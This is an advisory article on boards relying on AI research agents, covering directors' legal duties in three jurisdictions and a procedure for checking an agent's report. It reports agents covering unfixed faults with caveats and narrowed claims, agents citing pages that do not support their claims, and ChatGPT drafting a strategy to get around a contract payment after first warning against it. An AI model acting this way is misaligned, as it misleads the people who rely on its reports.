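The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 coauthors who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Conference reviewing is inconsistent, but these scores were far below the borderline.

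The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

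An agent could easily make the same leap in a board report. It might check three Polish wholesalers, find no exclusive contracts and write that exclusive contracts are not a feature of the market. The citations for all three could be accurate and the conclusion still wrong, if a fourth wholesaler has exclusive contracts.

The agents also had their drafts reviewed by a separate AI agent that saw only the finished paper. It did not accept a draft in any of about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without rethinking the research. The caveats in these papers covered faults that the agents had not repaired, though readers often take caveats as a sign of care.

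On the other hand, Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make a better story. The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up when the tests failed, which is better behaviour than a board can expect from every executive promoting a project.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions their own way, knew that AI had written the work. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared, but newer models may do better. The original authors had spent months on the questions, and no person attempted them in six days, so the study doesn't show that the agents did worse than a person would have in the same time. Board papers seldom need to be original, so the weak reasoning is more relevant to boards than the failure to produce publishable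 research.

### Which tasks suit an agent?

Agents are most likely to help where a director can check the output quickly and a wrong answer does little harm. Suppose an agent compares a board pack with the previous one and the company's public accounts, and lists ten apparent discrepancies. If each takes five minutes to check and seven prove harmless, the board has spent 50 minutes finding three real problems. An agent that was right only 30% of the time would be useless as a source of facts for a recommendation, but it could still be worth using to flag discrepancies.

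Finding public documents is similar, because a director can open and read them. An agent's mistakes matter even less when it suggests questions. "Which customers account for most of the distributor's sales?" is worth asking even if the agent suggested it for a bad reason. A director still has to put the question to management and insist on an answer, which Star's directors seldom did. If an agent finds no discrepancies, that is only weak evidence that there are none, because agents often ignore relevant material they have retrieved.

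Agents are more likely to make information worse when they combine facts into a new estimate or an overall verdict. AI-Q's multi-page summaries and the NeurIPS papers went wrong at those steps, and a director can't check the result by opening a single page. A valuation of the distributor might draw on twenty sources and several assumptions that appear in none of them. If an executive builds the valuation, the board can at least ask why she chose each assumption. An agent can also give an explanation, but it may not reflect how the agent arrived at the number.

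Facts that only insiders know pose a different danger. An agent that searches for problems at Salon 95 and finds nothing may write that there is "no evidence of misconduct". That could be accurate and still reassure directors who would otherwise have kept asking. The board would do better to ask people who work there. Shekshnia and Yakubovich note that chairs already organise site visits and encourage directors to talk to executives. If an agent saves directors a few hours of reading, they could use the time for these visits and conversations.

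## What does company law expect of directors who rely on AI?

Company law lets directors rely on information from other people if they do so in good faith and with due care, a principle called reasonable reliance. An AI research agent probably does not count as one of those people. Statutes in Australia and Delaware list the people directors may rely on, and neither list includes software. No court in Australia, Delaware or England seems to have decided whether a director was entitled to rely on an AI agent's report.

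### How reasonable reliance works

Boards could not function without this principle, because no director can recount the stock before approving the accounts. In the Polish example, directors who receive a market paper from the sales director may normally assume that he did the research until they have a reason to doubt it, such as a market figure five times last year's.

Whether directors met their duties depends on how they behaved, so relying on a figure can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong, and careless even if it turns out to be right. The error rates of AI agents therefore don't settle whether a board met its duties, but they affect how much checking is reasonable. A director who knows that the pages AI agents cite often don't support their claims will find it hard to argue that a long list of footnotes was enough reassurance.

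A director who cannot claim reasonable reliance is not automatically liable. Whoever brings the case must still show that the director fell below the required standard of care, and that standard differs between the three systems.

### Australia: sections 180 and 189

Section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and officers to use the care and diligence of a reasonable person who held the same office, with the same responsibilities, in a company in the same circumstances. Section 189 covers reliance on information or advice from employees, professional advisers, other directors and officers, and board committees on which the director does not sit. For employees and advisers, the director must have reasonable grounds to think that the person is competent in the matter. The director must also act in good faith and independently assess the information. If so, the court presumes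 that the reliance was reasonable unless someone proves otherwise.

The independent assessment is the hardest condition to meet with an agent's report. In the 2011 case *ASIC v Healey*, directors of the Centro property group approved accounts that classed well over A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Although management and the auditors had also missed the error, the court found the directors in breach because they knew enough about the group's debts to have noticed it. A director who knows the veterinary trade could also be in breach if they rely on an agent's report containing a figure that anyone in the trade would question.

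Justice Lee dismissed the case against Star Entertainment's seven non-executive directors in March 2026, and ASIC has said it will not appeal. According to Clayton Utz, the directors were entitled to rely on the chief executive and the chief lawyer to bring serious risks to the board, though neither did, and nothing had happened that should have made the directors stop trusting them. The Law Society Journal concludes that boards can rely on management only until obvious warning signs appear, and must then ask harder questions.

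The result is a weak precedent for passive directors to rely on. In his later judgment on penalties, Lee wrote that the non-executives were cleared partly because of how ASIC had framed its case, and that this "did not involve any endorsement" of how the board had worked. He found that almost none of the directors had pursued lines of inquiry with the rigour that a casino company required.

### What the judge said about AI

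Lee also commented on AI in the case. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, a Clayton Utz briefing, call it the first Australian case to deal with AI in a board setting. Lee did not object to directors using AI to get through their papers. He thought it would be "jejune to deny" that many already do so informally, as the AICD reports. He suggested that "principled and transparent" use could relieve some of the overload, but he wanted any use to be "controlled and transparent" and thought it prudent for boards to discuss it and adopt formal policies.

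Lee did not change the director's own responsibility. The court's summary of the judgment, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196*, states that technology may assist comprehension but "cannot displace human judgment". It adds that directors cannot plead an inability to cope with the volume of information, because boards must control what they receive. A director who reads only an AI summary of a 220-page pack would therefore be taking a risk, although Lee did not say exactly how much of the original a director must read.

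The conduct in the case mostly took place from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and no finding of liability depended on AI. Lee's comments on AI were therefore *obiter*, meaning they were not needed to decide the case. Later courts may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them.

A less noticed part of the judgment could matter more to directors who use agents privately. According to the court's summary, if an officer lacked certain information, it was irrelevant that a reasonable officer who had it would have taken further steps. The court judged directors on what they knew, and an agent can change that. Suppose a director asks an agent about the Polish distributor the night before the meeting and learns that the largest customer is building its own warehouse. If she says nothing and votes for the deal, she can no longer claim that management left her uninformed. She might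 have been legally safer not asking, which is an awkward incentive for the law to create. The sensible response is to raise the point at the meeting.

### Two shareholders who followed ChatGPT

*WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, a New South Wales Supreme Court case, involved AI advice, though not a board paper. Three shareholders held equal stakes in Lanmar, an engineering and consulting firm in Canberra, through companies they controlled. Two of them, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, thought the third, Drew Landes, was not doing his share of the work, and asked ChatGPT how to force him out. Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* reports that ChatGPT produced a "resolution framework" that wrongly treated a dispute between directors as a matter of employment law.

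The court found oppression under section 232 of the Corporations Act, which protects shareholders from unfair treatment. Reports differ on the remedy. Australasian Lawyer reports that the court ordered the directors to sell the company, while Sladen Legal's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* refers to a forced sale of shares on the open market.

Because the claim was about oppression and not lack of care, the case doesn't establish what counts as reasonable reliance on AI. It does show that following a chatbot's advice does not defeat an oppression claim. Checking citations would not have caught ChatGPT's mistake, which was to treat a dispute with a fellow owner as a problem of managing a poor employee. Even if the plan had been well sourced, every step would have been wrong to take against a fellow owner. A company lawyer would probably have spotted this within minutes.

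### Delaware: is software a "person"?

Most large American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its company law matters well beyond the state. Under section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reliance on any other person the company has selected with reasonable care, on matters the director reasonably believes to be within that person's expertise. Uebler (2010), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware’s General Corporation Law*, points out that directors often rely on lawyers, economists and investment bankers, and that the section encourages them to.

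Delaware courts limit the protection directors get from relying on reports and experts. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, with no valuation study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they could not rely on the talk as a report, because the chief executive himself knew little about the terms. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed ways a shareholder can defeat a claim of reliance on an expert, such as showing that the directors did not really rely on the expert, that they could not reasonably have thought the subject was within the expert's competence, or that the company chose the expert carelessly.

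The argument against including AI is that Section 141(e) protects reliance on officers, employees, committees and "any other person", and software is none of these. An article on JD Supra raises the same problem under California's statute, which also lists the people whose reports a director may use. On this view, a director can rely on the analyst who checked an agent's report, or on the consultant who put their name to it, but not on the agent. The checking matters because it puts a competent person's judgement behind the report, which an employee who forwards it unread does not do.

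The contrary case has some force. Delaware law generally uses "person" to include companies, so a director could claim to be relying on the agent's vendor. That claim seems weak for a general-purpose product, whose vendor has never considered the Polish market and usually warns customers to check the output. It would be stronger for a specialist tool that the vendor had built and tested for the task. A director might also argue that an agent's report becomes one of the company's "records" once it is on file. But then a company could make any document safe to rely on by saving it, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

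A court could also read the section broadly because of its purpose. If the aim is to encourage directors to inform themselves, denying protection to those who consult a useful tool seems perverse. Uebler argues for a broad reading on a different question, that even directors with a personal interest in a deal should be protected. Mojica, in *AI In The C-Suite*, discusses how the section should apply in an age of algorithms. Still, the narrow reading fits the words better, and a careful board would plan as if it were right.

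The table shows how the narrow reading applies to the four ways an agent's findings reach a board. The last column is a prediction, not settled law.

| Route | Whom the director relies on | Would section 141(e) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant's report | The consultancy | Probably, if the company chose it with care |
| Management's board paper | The executive who presents it | Probably, unless there are warning signs |
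| Board software | Nobody, unless an officer checked the output | Doubtful |
| The director's own use | Nobody | Probably not |

Directors seem best protected where they are least likely to know that anyone used AI. If a respected consultant submits a report with sources that an AI agent invented, and doesn't disclose the use of AI, the board's trust in the consultant may still be reasonable. This gives directors a legal reason not to ask about AI, though a board that has read about Deloitte's refund in Australia would find it increasingly hard to say that it never thought to ask. Sharry and colleagues want management to be open about using AI to write board papers, and directors to be open about using it to digest them.

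The dispute over "person" may also matter less than the amount of legal writing about it suggests. Delaware courts generally find a breach of the duty of care only where directors were grossly negligent. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. A director of such a company who relied foolishly but honestly on an agent would probably owe no damages, even without section 141(e).

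### Delaware: the duty to watch for trouble

The exemption does not cover bad faith, which is the basis of a different kind of claim, named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company. These claims concern a board's duty to oversee the business. Delaware courts now hold directors liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored the problems reported through it. Either way, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest theory in corporation law on which to win.

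Such claims occasionally get past the first stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) followed the deaths of three people who had eaten contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board apparently had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety, the most important risk for a company with a single product.

AI agents matter here when they form part of the reporting system. The maker of veterinary kits might have an agent read all customer complaints and send the board a monthly summary. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that directors would have to make a good-faith effort to design, validate and supervise such a system, but would not have to understand its mechanics, and that some error is inevitable. It also warns that Delaware law does not protect "blind reliance". *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight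 Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) adds that AI systems often work as black boxes, which makes monitoring harder.

An inaccurate summary would therefore rarely be enough for a *Caremark* claim. If the agent missed a cluster of faulty kits, the board would still have had a reporting system, even though that system failed. The position would change if the quality manager had told the board three times that the agent was dropping serious complaints and the directors had done nothing. A single bad market report about Poland would probably not come under *Caremark* at all, because it involves ordinary business risk rather than a failure to watch for wrongdoing or danger.

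### England: independent judgement and reasonable care

England has no equivalent of section 141(e) or section 189. Two sections of the Companies Act 2006 set the duties, and judges decide case by case how far directors may rely on others.

Section 173 requires a director to exercise independent judgement. Lord Goldsmith, explaining the bill to the House of Lords in 2006, said that directors could rely on the advice or work of others as long as the final judgement was their own. Using an agent is therefore not a breach in itself, but a director who voted however the agent recommended would probably be in breach, even if the recommendation was good.

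Section 174 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director must have the knowledge and skill reasonably expected of anyone doing that job, and must also use any greater expertise they have. If an agent's forecast contains an accounting error, a former auditor on the board may be at fault for missing it even if a colleague with a marketing background is not.

Two cases from 2001 show when directors may rely on other people's expertise. In *Re Continental Assurance*, the liquidators of a collapsed insurer sued its directors. The non-executives had met often, questioned management closely and relied on the finance director and the auditors for the specialist accounting. The judge thought this was reasonable, although the accounting was wrong. In *Re Bradcrown*, a finance director went along with transactions that stripped his company of its assets. He pointed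 out that professional advisers had been involved, but he had asked no questions and formed no view of his own, and the judge disqualified him.

The collapse of Barings bank is the closest parallel to a convincing but false report. Senior managers accepted large profits reported by Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, without understanding how supposedly low-risk trading could produce them. In *Re Barings (No 5)* (1999), the judge accepted that directors may delegate and trust competent people to a reasonable extent. But they must still supervise those people and know enough about the business to do so. An AI agent's report on a business that none of the directors understands would raise the same difficulty, because nobody on the board could tell whether it made sense.

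To win damages, claimants must also prove that the directors' breach caused their loss. Casemine's *Sharp & Other Claimants Listed in the GLO Register v. Blank* summarises a claim by more than 5,800 shareholders for about £385 million from five former directors over Lloyds' 2008 takeover of HBOS. The judge found in 2019 that the directors should have told shareholders about HBOS's emergency funding, but the claim failed because the shareholders could not prove that the information would have changed the result. A company suing its directors over an agent's false statement would similarly have to show that the statement caused the loss. An English court can also excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably.

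| | Australia | Delaware | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | A reasonable person in the same office | Gross negligence | A reasonably diligent person, raised by the director's own expertise |
| Rule on reliance | Section 189 | Section 141(e) | Case law |
| What the director must contribute | Good faith and an independent assessment | Good faith and a reasonable belief that the expert is competent | Independent judgement and continuing supervision |
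| Does the rule name AI? | No | No | No |

A director who relies carelessly on an AI agent therefore probably faces the greatest legal risk in Australia and the least in Delaware. In Australia, a regulator can seek penalties and disqualification without waiting for shareholders to sue.

### Could it be careless not to use an agent?

A court might also one day fault a board for not using AI. Maddocks, an Australian law firm, reports that some academics already suggest a positive duty to use it, though no specific rules exist yet. One reason for such a duty, given in Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom*, is that the tools could make directors less dependent on management for information. Lee's refusal to accept overload as an excuse also lends it support, and that excuse is weaker still if software can find a warning in the appendix of a long board pack.

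The best-known precedent for a duty to adopt useful technology comes from shipping, not company law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

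In such cases, judges often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Suppose that a failed entry into Poland would cost €2 million, and that an agent has a 10% chance of finding the wholesaler's exclusive contract when management would have missed it. The expected benefit is €200,000, far more than the cost of the few hours needed to run the agent and check its findings. But the agent might also lead the board to a bad decision. If it had a 12% chance of introducing an error that cost the same €2 million, the expected harm would be €240,000, and the board would be better off without it. Nobody has measured either probability for real board decisions. The radio was an easier case because few people doubted that hearing the forecast made a tug safer.

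A general duty to use agents therefore seems unlikely for now. Courts are more likely to fault a board for failing to make an obvious inquiry, whatever tool it might have used. If a newspaper had reported the wholesaler's contract, the complaint would be that nobody looked, when an ordinary web search would have found the report. The availability of agents may still gradually raise expectations of what directors should find out for themselves.

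### Krafton and the chat logs

Whatever a director asks an AI system may later appear in court. The clearest example is the March 2026 Delaware ruling in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026). Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million, plus up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left three of the studio's leaders in control and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for specified causes.

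By May 2025, Krafton's finance team expected a sequel to the game *Subnautica* to trigger an extra payment of about $192 million, roughly twice what Krafton then thought the studio was worth. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, wanted to avoid paying. His head of corporate development warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the payment would be difficult to cancel.

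When he kept asking, ChatGPT suggested an internal task force. It later drafted a strategy in case negotiations failed, which included locking down the studio's access to the platform where it sold its games. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. Krafton then dismissed all three leaders. Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract, reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the payment. She left damages for a second phase.

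The case was about a contract, not directors' duties, so it does not interpret section 141(e). Both the colleague and ChatGPT gave Kim sound warnings at first, so inaccuracy was not the main problem. ChatGPT supplied a way around the warning when he asked for one, much as an agent asked to "build the case" for an acquisition will produce arguments for it.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the payment. The deletions made little difference, because he had described ChatGPT's answer to a colleague on Slack and shared the later strategy with another colleague. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes the case as one of a growing number in which chatbot records have become evidence against users.

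Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's direct use of AI may not be privileged (protected from disclosure as legal advice) if no lawyer is involved. Directors may still assume that their conversations with AI are confidential, especially when they ask about legal matters. According to Sharry and colleagues, a lawyer's advice might also lose the protection it already had if someone puts it into an outside AI system. They recommend treating AI chats like emails, which a company may have to hand over in a lawsuit or to a regulator.

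Logs can also help a director. In the Star case, the judge had little beyond the minutes to show what the non-executives had asked. A log would be good evidence of care if it showed that a director had asked about the distributor's largest customer, opened the sources and drafted a question for management. A company that routinely deletes its chats loses that evidence as well as any embarrassing material. Once a dispute is likely, deleting chats can also count against the company.

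## What should be checked before a board acts on an agent's report?

Before a board acts on an agent's report, a named person should check every claim that could change the decision against its original source. Even a long report probably has only a handful of these claims, so checking them takes hours rather than weeks. Checking a random sample of the other claims can reveal careless work, but it can't show that the decisive claims are right. Someone should also look for important facts the report left out.

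### Eight steps, in order

Each step guards against a failure that has already happened in a published report or a test, or that the Polish examples illustrate.

1. List the claims the decision turns on. For each claim, ask whether the board would decide differently if the claim were false, or if the number were half as large. The list should include figures without a footnote, such as the €6 million sales forecast for Poland. It should also include anything the report takes for granted, such as access to a wholesaler.
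2. Open each source. Deloitte's reports for governments in Australia and Canada cited papers that do not exist. If a link is dead, search for the title.
3. Read the passage. In the PwC test, all of GPT-5.4's links opened, but fewer than half of the cited pages supported the claim. The checker should copy the supporting sentence into the record and read the text around it for conditions.
4. Trace the claim to its origin. If the cited page took a figure from somewhere else, follow it back to whoever collected the data. The trail behind EY's loyalty-points figure ended at a McKinsey report that does not exist.
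5. Check the date and scope. The right number for the wrong country or year is still wrong. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Do’s and Don’ts of Using AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that has data only up to 2023 and will probably misjudge an acquisition target. An agent can search for newer figures, but it can also find old pages.
6. Recompute the numbers. EY's report used $200 billion for two different totals.
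7. Search for contrary evidence. This step looks for omissions, so it can't start from the report's own footnotes. Ask an agent for the case against the proposal in a new conversation, search the company's old board papers and talk to someone who knows the trade. Find out which of the original agent's searches failed, because a court register that did not load can turn into "no lawsuits found".
8. Record who checked each claim, when, and what they found. Deloitte admitted only after publication that it had not followed its review process in Australia. A record would have shown the gap earlier.

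Checking that each source exists before recomputing any numbers saves time, because there is little point in recomputing a number that has no real source. If the person checking the report also uses an agent to check it, they should write down their own verdict before seeing the agent's, since people seem to follow wrong advice less when they have already decided.

### A worked example

Suppose the British maker of veterinary kits is deciding whether to buy the Polish distributor for €3 million. An agent's report contains 120 claims. The chair and the finance director agree that the decision depends on eight of them, and two staff members check all eight.

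| Claim in the report | What the checkers find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sales rose 12% last year | The filed accounts agree | Holds |
| The distributor supplies 140 clinics | Its customer list agrees | Holds |
| The Polish market is growing 9% a year | Every article repeats one press release, and official statistics show 2% | Wrong |
| Dependence on large customers is "moderate" | One chain accounts for 40% of sales and is building its own warehouse | Wrong |
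| A search found no lawsuits | The court register had not loaded, but a second search finds none | Holds |
| The price is five times annual profit | The report used the 2023 profit of €600,000, and last year's was €400,000, so the price is 7.5 times profit | Wrong |
| The sales licence passes to the buyer | The cited guide does not exist, but a Polish lawyer confirms the rule | Holds, with a new source |
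| The main supplier's contract runs until 2030 | It does, but the supplier can end it if the distributor changes hands | True but incomplete |

The board now knows that it would be paying 7.5 times profit for a company that could lose its largest customer and its main supplier. It might still buy at a lower price, or on condition that the supplier agrees to stay.

If the checkers had just opened the links, they would have questioned only the claim about the licence, which was correct. They found the serious problems by reading further, tracing the growth figure, checking which year the profit came from and asking about customers.

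### What can a random sample show?

Checking the eight decisive claims leaves 112 that nobody has examined. A random sample is a common way to judge a large batch, and the calculation is fairly simple. Suppose that a report contains $N$ claims, that $k$ of them are wrong, and that a checker picks $n$ at random. The probability of finding at least one wrong claim is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

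The fraction is the chance that all $n$ sampled claims come from the $N-k$ correct ones. If six of the 120 claims are wrong, the checker needs to sample 47 to have at least a 95% chance of including a wrong one. The chance is 94.9% with 46 claims and 95.3% with 47.

| Wrong claims out of 120 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 114 |
| 3 | 76 |
| 6 | 47 |
| 12 | 26 |
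| 24 | 13 |

The formula works even if the errors are related to one another, but it assumes that the claims are chosen at random and that the checker recognises every error. An author who picks the claims will probably pick ones they are sure of, so the checker should number the claims and use a spreadsheet to select them at random. A checker who catches only three-quarters of errors would need a sample of 63 claims instead of 47.

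Sampling is most useful for detecting a report that has errors throughout. Checking thirteen claims is usually enough to find an error if a fifth of the report's claims are wrong. If the sample contains an error, the checker should find its cause and check every other claim from the same source, since those claims may have the same problem.

A clean sample is much weaker evidence that the eight decisive claims are correct. A sample of 47 has a 61% chance of leaving out any particular claim and about a 1 in 2,700 chance of including all eight. If the price multiple were the only error in the report, the sample would probably miss it and the report would appear to have no errors.

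The 95% is also only the chance of finding at least one error. If six claims are wrong, a sample of 47 will contain two or three of them on average. Sampling a report's claims also cannot reveal facts the report omits.

### Who should do the checking?

Management should do most of the checking. Whoever wrote the board paper can carry out steps 2 to 6, and the executive sponsor should answer for the result. In step 1, however, an executive who wants the deal could leave an inconvenient claim off the list. Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025), in *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide from the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), warn of "circular governance", where the people under oversight dictate its terms. They were writing about management's reports on the company's own AI, but the same danger exists here. The chair should therefore agree the list before the checking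 starts, and any director should be free to add to it.

The company secretary controls what goes into the board pack. AICD's *AI use by directors and boards*, published in late 2025, suggests that this role may matter more once management uses AI, because someone has to make sure that a person has verified any AI work the papers rely on. Few company secretaries know the Polish veterinary trade, so they should not have to decide whether a claim is true. They can confirm that the record is complete, open a few of the sources and send back a paper that fails either check. In many companies, that would be a change from putting papers into the pack unread.

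Once or twice a year, internal audit, the team that tests whether a company's own controls work, could pick several past papers at random, repeat the checks and report how often the original checkers were wrong. Checking every paper would take the team too long, but a sample would give the board an error rate for its own papers, which no published benchmark can supply. A small charity could ask its outside accountant to do the same for a single paper.

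Directors should read the evidence for one or two decisive claims themselves. They are well placed to lead the search for contrary evidence because they did not write the proposal, but they should not redo management's work. AICD's red flags include a director using AI to perform management's functions or instead of asking management questions.

A director's own agent may also contradict the board paper. DeNicola and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance who in management the director should take the finding to, ideally before the meeting, and when to involve the chair. That seems sensible for a disputed market figure, but if the finding suggests that management has hidden something, it would be better to go to the chair first.

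The other directors need to see the finding too. An article on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, points out that if each director asks AI for a summary, each may be relying on a different one. A shared record of the checks would at least give them the same evidence to discuss.

### How much checking does a decision need?

The effort should depend mainly on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how easily the board could reverse it.

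| Use of the report | Example | What to check | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background reading | An overview of the Polish market before a strategy day | Any fact that a director plans to repeat | The reader |
| A decision the board can reverse | A six-month trial of online sales in Poland | The decisive claims, using all eight steps | The author |
| A commitment the board can't reverse | Buying the distributor | The decisive claims, using all eight steps, plus a random sample of the rest | The author and someone outside the sponsor's team, with specialists where needed |

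A board can come to treat background reading as evidence without anyone noticing. A director might read that the market is growing 9% a year, and three months later the figure appears in a proposal as something "the board has already seen". Marking background reports as unchecked on every page makes this less likely.

AICD advises boards to start with tasks where AI can add value without being 100% accurate. It also advises against using AI in a meeting if nobody can verify the output immediately. If a director asks an agent about a competitor during a meeting, the answer may prompt a good question, but the board should postpone any decision that depends on it. AICD suggests hearing from directors before anyone consults the AI, so its answer does not anchor the discussion.

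### What goes in the provenance record?

A provenance record should let someone who was not involved work out how a claim reached the board. It needs to contain

- the exact question and any follow-up requests, since their wording can tilt the report
- the tool, its version and the date
- any documents that the user uploaded and any websites that the user excluded
- the sources that the agent opened, with saved copies of those behind the decisive claims
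- the searches that failed
- the result of each check, with the checker's name.

The company has to collect this when the agent produces the report, because asking the same question later may not reproduce it. Web pages change and, as Sandlin and colleagues note, AI models can give inconsistent results even with identical inputs. The entry for one decisive claim might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
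|---|---|
| Claim | The Polish market is growing 9% a year |
| Source the agent cited | A trade magazine article from March 2026 |
| Supporting sentence | Copied from the article, with a saved copy of the page |
| Origin | A manufacturer's press release that gives no data |
| Contrary evidence | The statistics office gives 2% for 2025 |
| Result | Wrong, and the board paper now says 2% |
| Checked by | The market analyst on 12 October and the finance manager on 13 October |

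The checkers' names matter because they give the board someone to question. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *Governing the Board’s Own Use of AI* (2026) explains that a board can vet and question human sources, whose own duties and professional exposure back what they provide. A board can't vet or question an AI tool in this way, and the tool has no duties or professional exposure of its own.

A company could keep a two-page record of who verified the decisive claims and still delete transcripts, drafts and chat histories on schedule. Some legal advice seems to discourage such a record, because an opponent could use any extra document in court, but the warnings mostly concern those other materials. Goodwin recommends treating the approved minutes as the only official record of a meeting and deleting other material on a regular schedule, with an automatic stop when litigation requires the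 company to keep it. DeNicola and colleagues worry that outsiders could pick misleading passages out of directors' exploratory questions. The verification record should leave out legal advice, since Goodwin recommends keeping legal content apart from ordinary business analysis.

### What should the board paper disclose?

Directors learn almost nothing from the line "AI assisted in the preparation of this paper", because it could refer to a spelling check or the entire market analysis. A useful disclosure for the distributor paper might read as follows.

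> We used an AI research agent on 5 October to research the market, customers and competitors. We asked it whether the company should buy the distributor. Two people checked the eight claims in the appendix against their original sources and corrected three. We checked a random sample of 13 of the other 112 claims and found no errors. We have not checked the remaining 99.

Authors will probably want to delete the last sentence more than any other, but it stops a director from assuming that somebody has checked everything.

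The Mondaq article proposes requiring anyone who uses AI to prepare board papers to review the draft and warrant to the directors that they have done so. A warranty attached to specific claims would be harder to give carelessly than a general one. The board can write the same disclosure into its contracts with outside advisers, which would also establish whether they used AI.

Board software could make some of these checks easier. The Real Estate Institute of New South Wales has an AI adviser called Alice that answers from the organisation's own documents. According to AICD, Alice asks permission before using outside information, so directors know which kind of source an answer came from. They still have to check whether the answer is right.

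### What do board policies and professional guidance require?

Few boards have rules about accuracy. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) gives detailed results from the company survey mentioned earlier. Of the 72 public companies that answered a question about rules for directors' use of AI, 51% had none specific to the board, 28% had guidance on security, confidentiality or legal privilege, and 26% had rules on acceptable use. Only 8%, or about six companies, expected human review, source validation or accuracy checks.

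This imbalance is understandable, because a leaked board paper causes an immediate scandal while a wrong market figure may go unnoticed for years. Directors seem to want rules. In *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, a study from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), board members put secure, approved tools and clear guidelines ahead of training. Goodwin's suggested policy covers approved tools, access, retention and the review of AI-generated drafts. But an approved tool can still produce a wrong figure, so a board could also require a named person to read the source of every decisive claim before it enters the board pack.

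*Using AI on board papers* (Bolton, 2026) reports that Telstra, the Australian telecoms company, built a secure agent for its directors, who had to complete training on how to evaluate AI output before they could use it. Telstra's company secretary suggests three guardrails, one of which is that directors should be able to see where information comes from and validate it.

AICD says its 2025 publication is meant to prompt discussion, not to set out better practice. The institute wants people to verify AI output, and it wants companies to list the board's use of AI in an internal register and decide how long to keep the records. In the foreword to AICD's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), the Australian industry minister writes that boards will increasingly need clear and transparent guidelines for using AI in their own deliberations.

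In PwC's advice, DeNicola and colleagues also recommend human review and deciding how to retain prompts. PwC is keener than AICD on directors using AI to gather their own evidence. AICD worries that directors with too much detail will start doing management's job, and prefers them to ask management for any missing information. PwC sells advice on AI, which may explain some of its enthusiasm. Its Middle East firm also published reports whose sources did not support the text, so good advice from one part of a firm does not guarantee good practice throughout it.

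NACD's guide is about how a board should oversee the company's AI, but some of its suggestions also help with checking an agent's report. It recommends asking management for a map of the AI tools in use and the data they can reach, and looking for policies that establish where datasets came from. Without such a map, a board will find it hard to know which papers need a disclosure. In NACD's 2025 survey, only 21% of boards said they had audited where their companies were using AI.

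The International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, cover the quality of evidence in more detail. ISA 500 requires auditors to consider whether the information they use as evidence is relevant and reliable. If the company produced the information, they must also test its accuracy and completeness where necessary. ISA 620 requires auditors who engage an expert to evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, then examine the expert's findings, assumptions, methods and source data. ISA 620 defines an expert as an individual or an organisation, so an auditor would presumably have to treat an agent's report as information to test, not as an expert's opinion.

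In August, IAASB (2026) proposed stronger requirements for evaluating the relevance and reliability of information, and a revised definition of audit evidence for a digital environment. The proposals set general principles rather than rules for particular technologies. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027. In November, IAASB also published the first part of a guide to managing the quality of AI tools used in audits, according to *International News* (2026) from ISCA, Singapore's accountancy institute.

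These standards bind auditors, not boards, and auditors mostly examine accounts for past periods. The claims that matter most to a board are often about the future. Still, a board could use the two questions in ISA 620 and ask whether the source was competent and whether its data and assumptions are sound.

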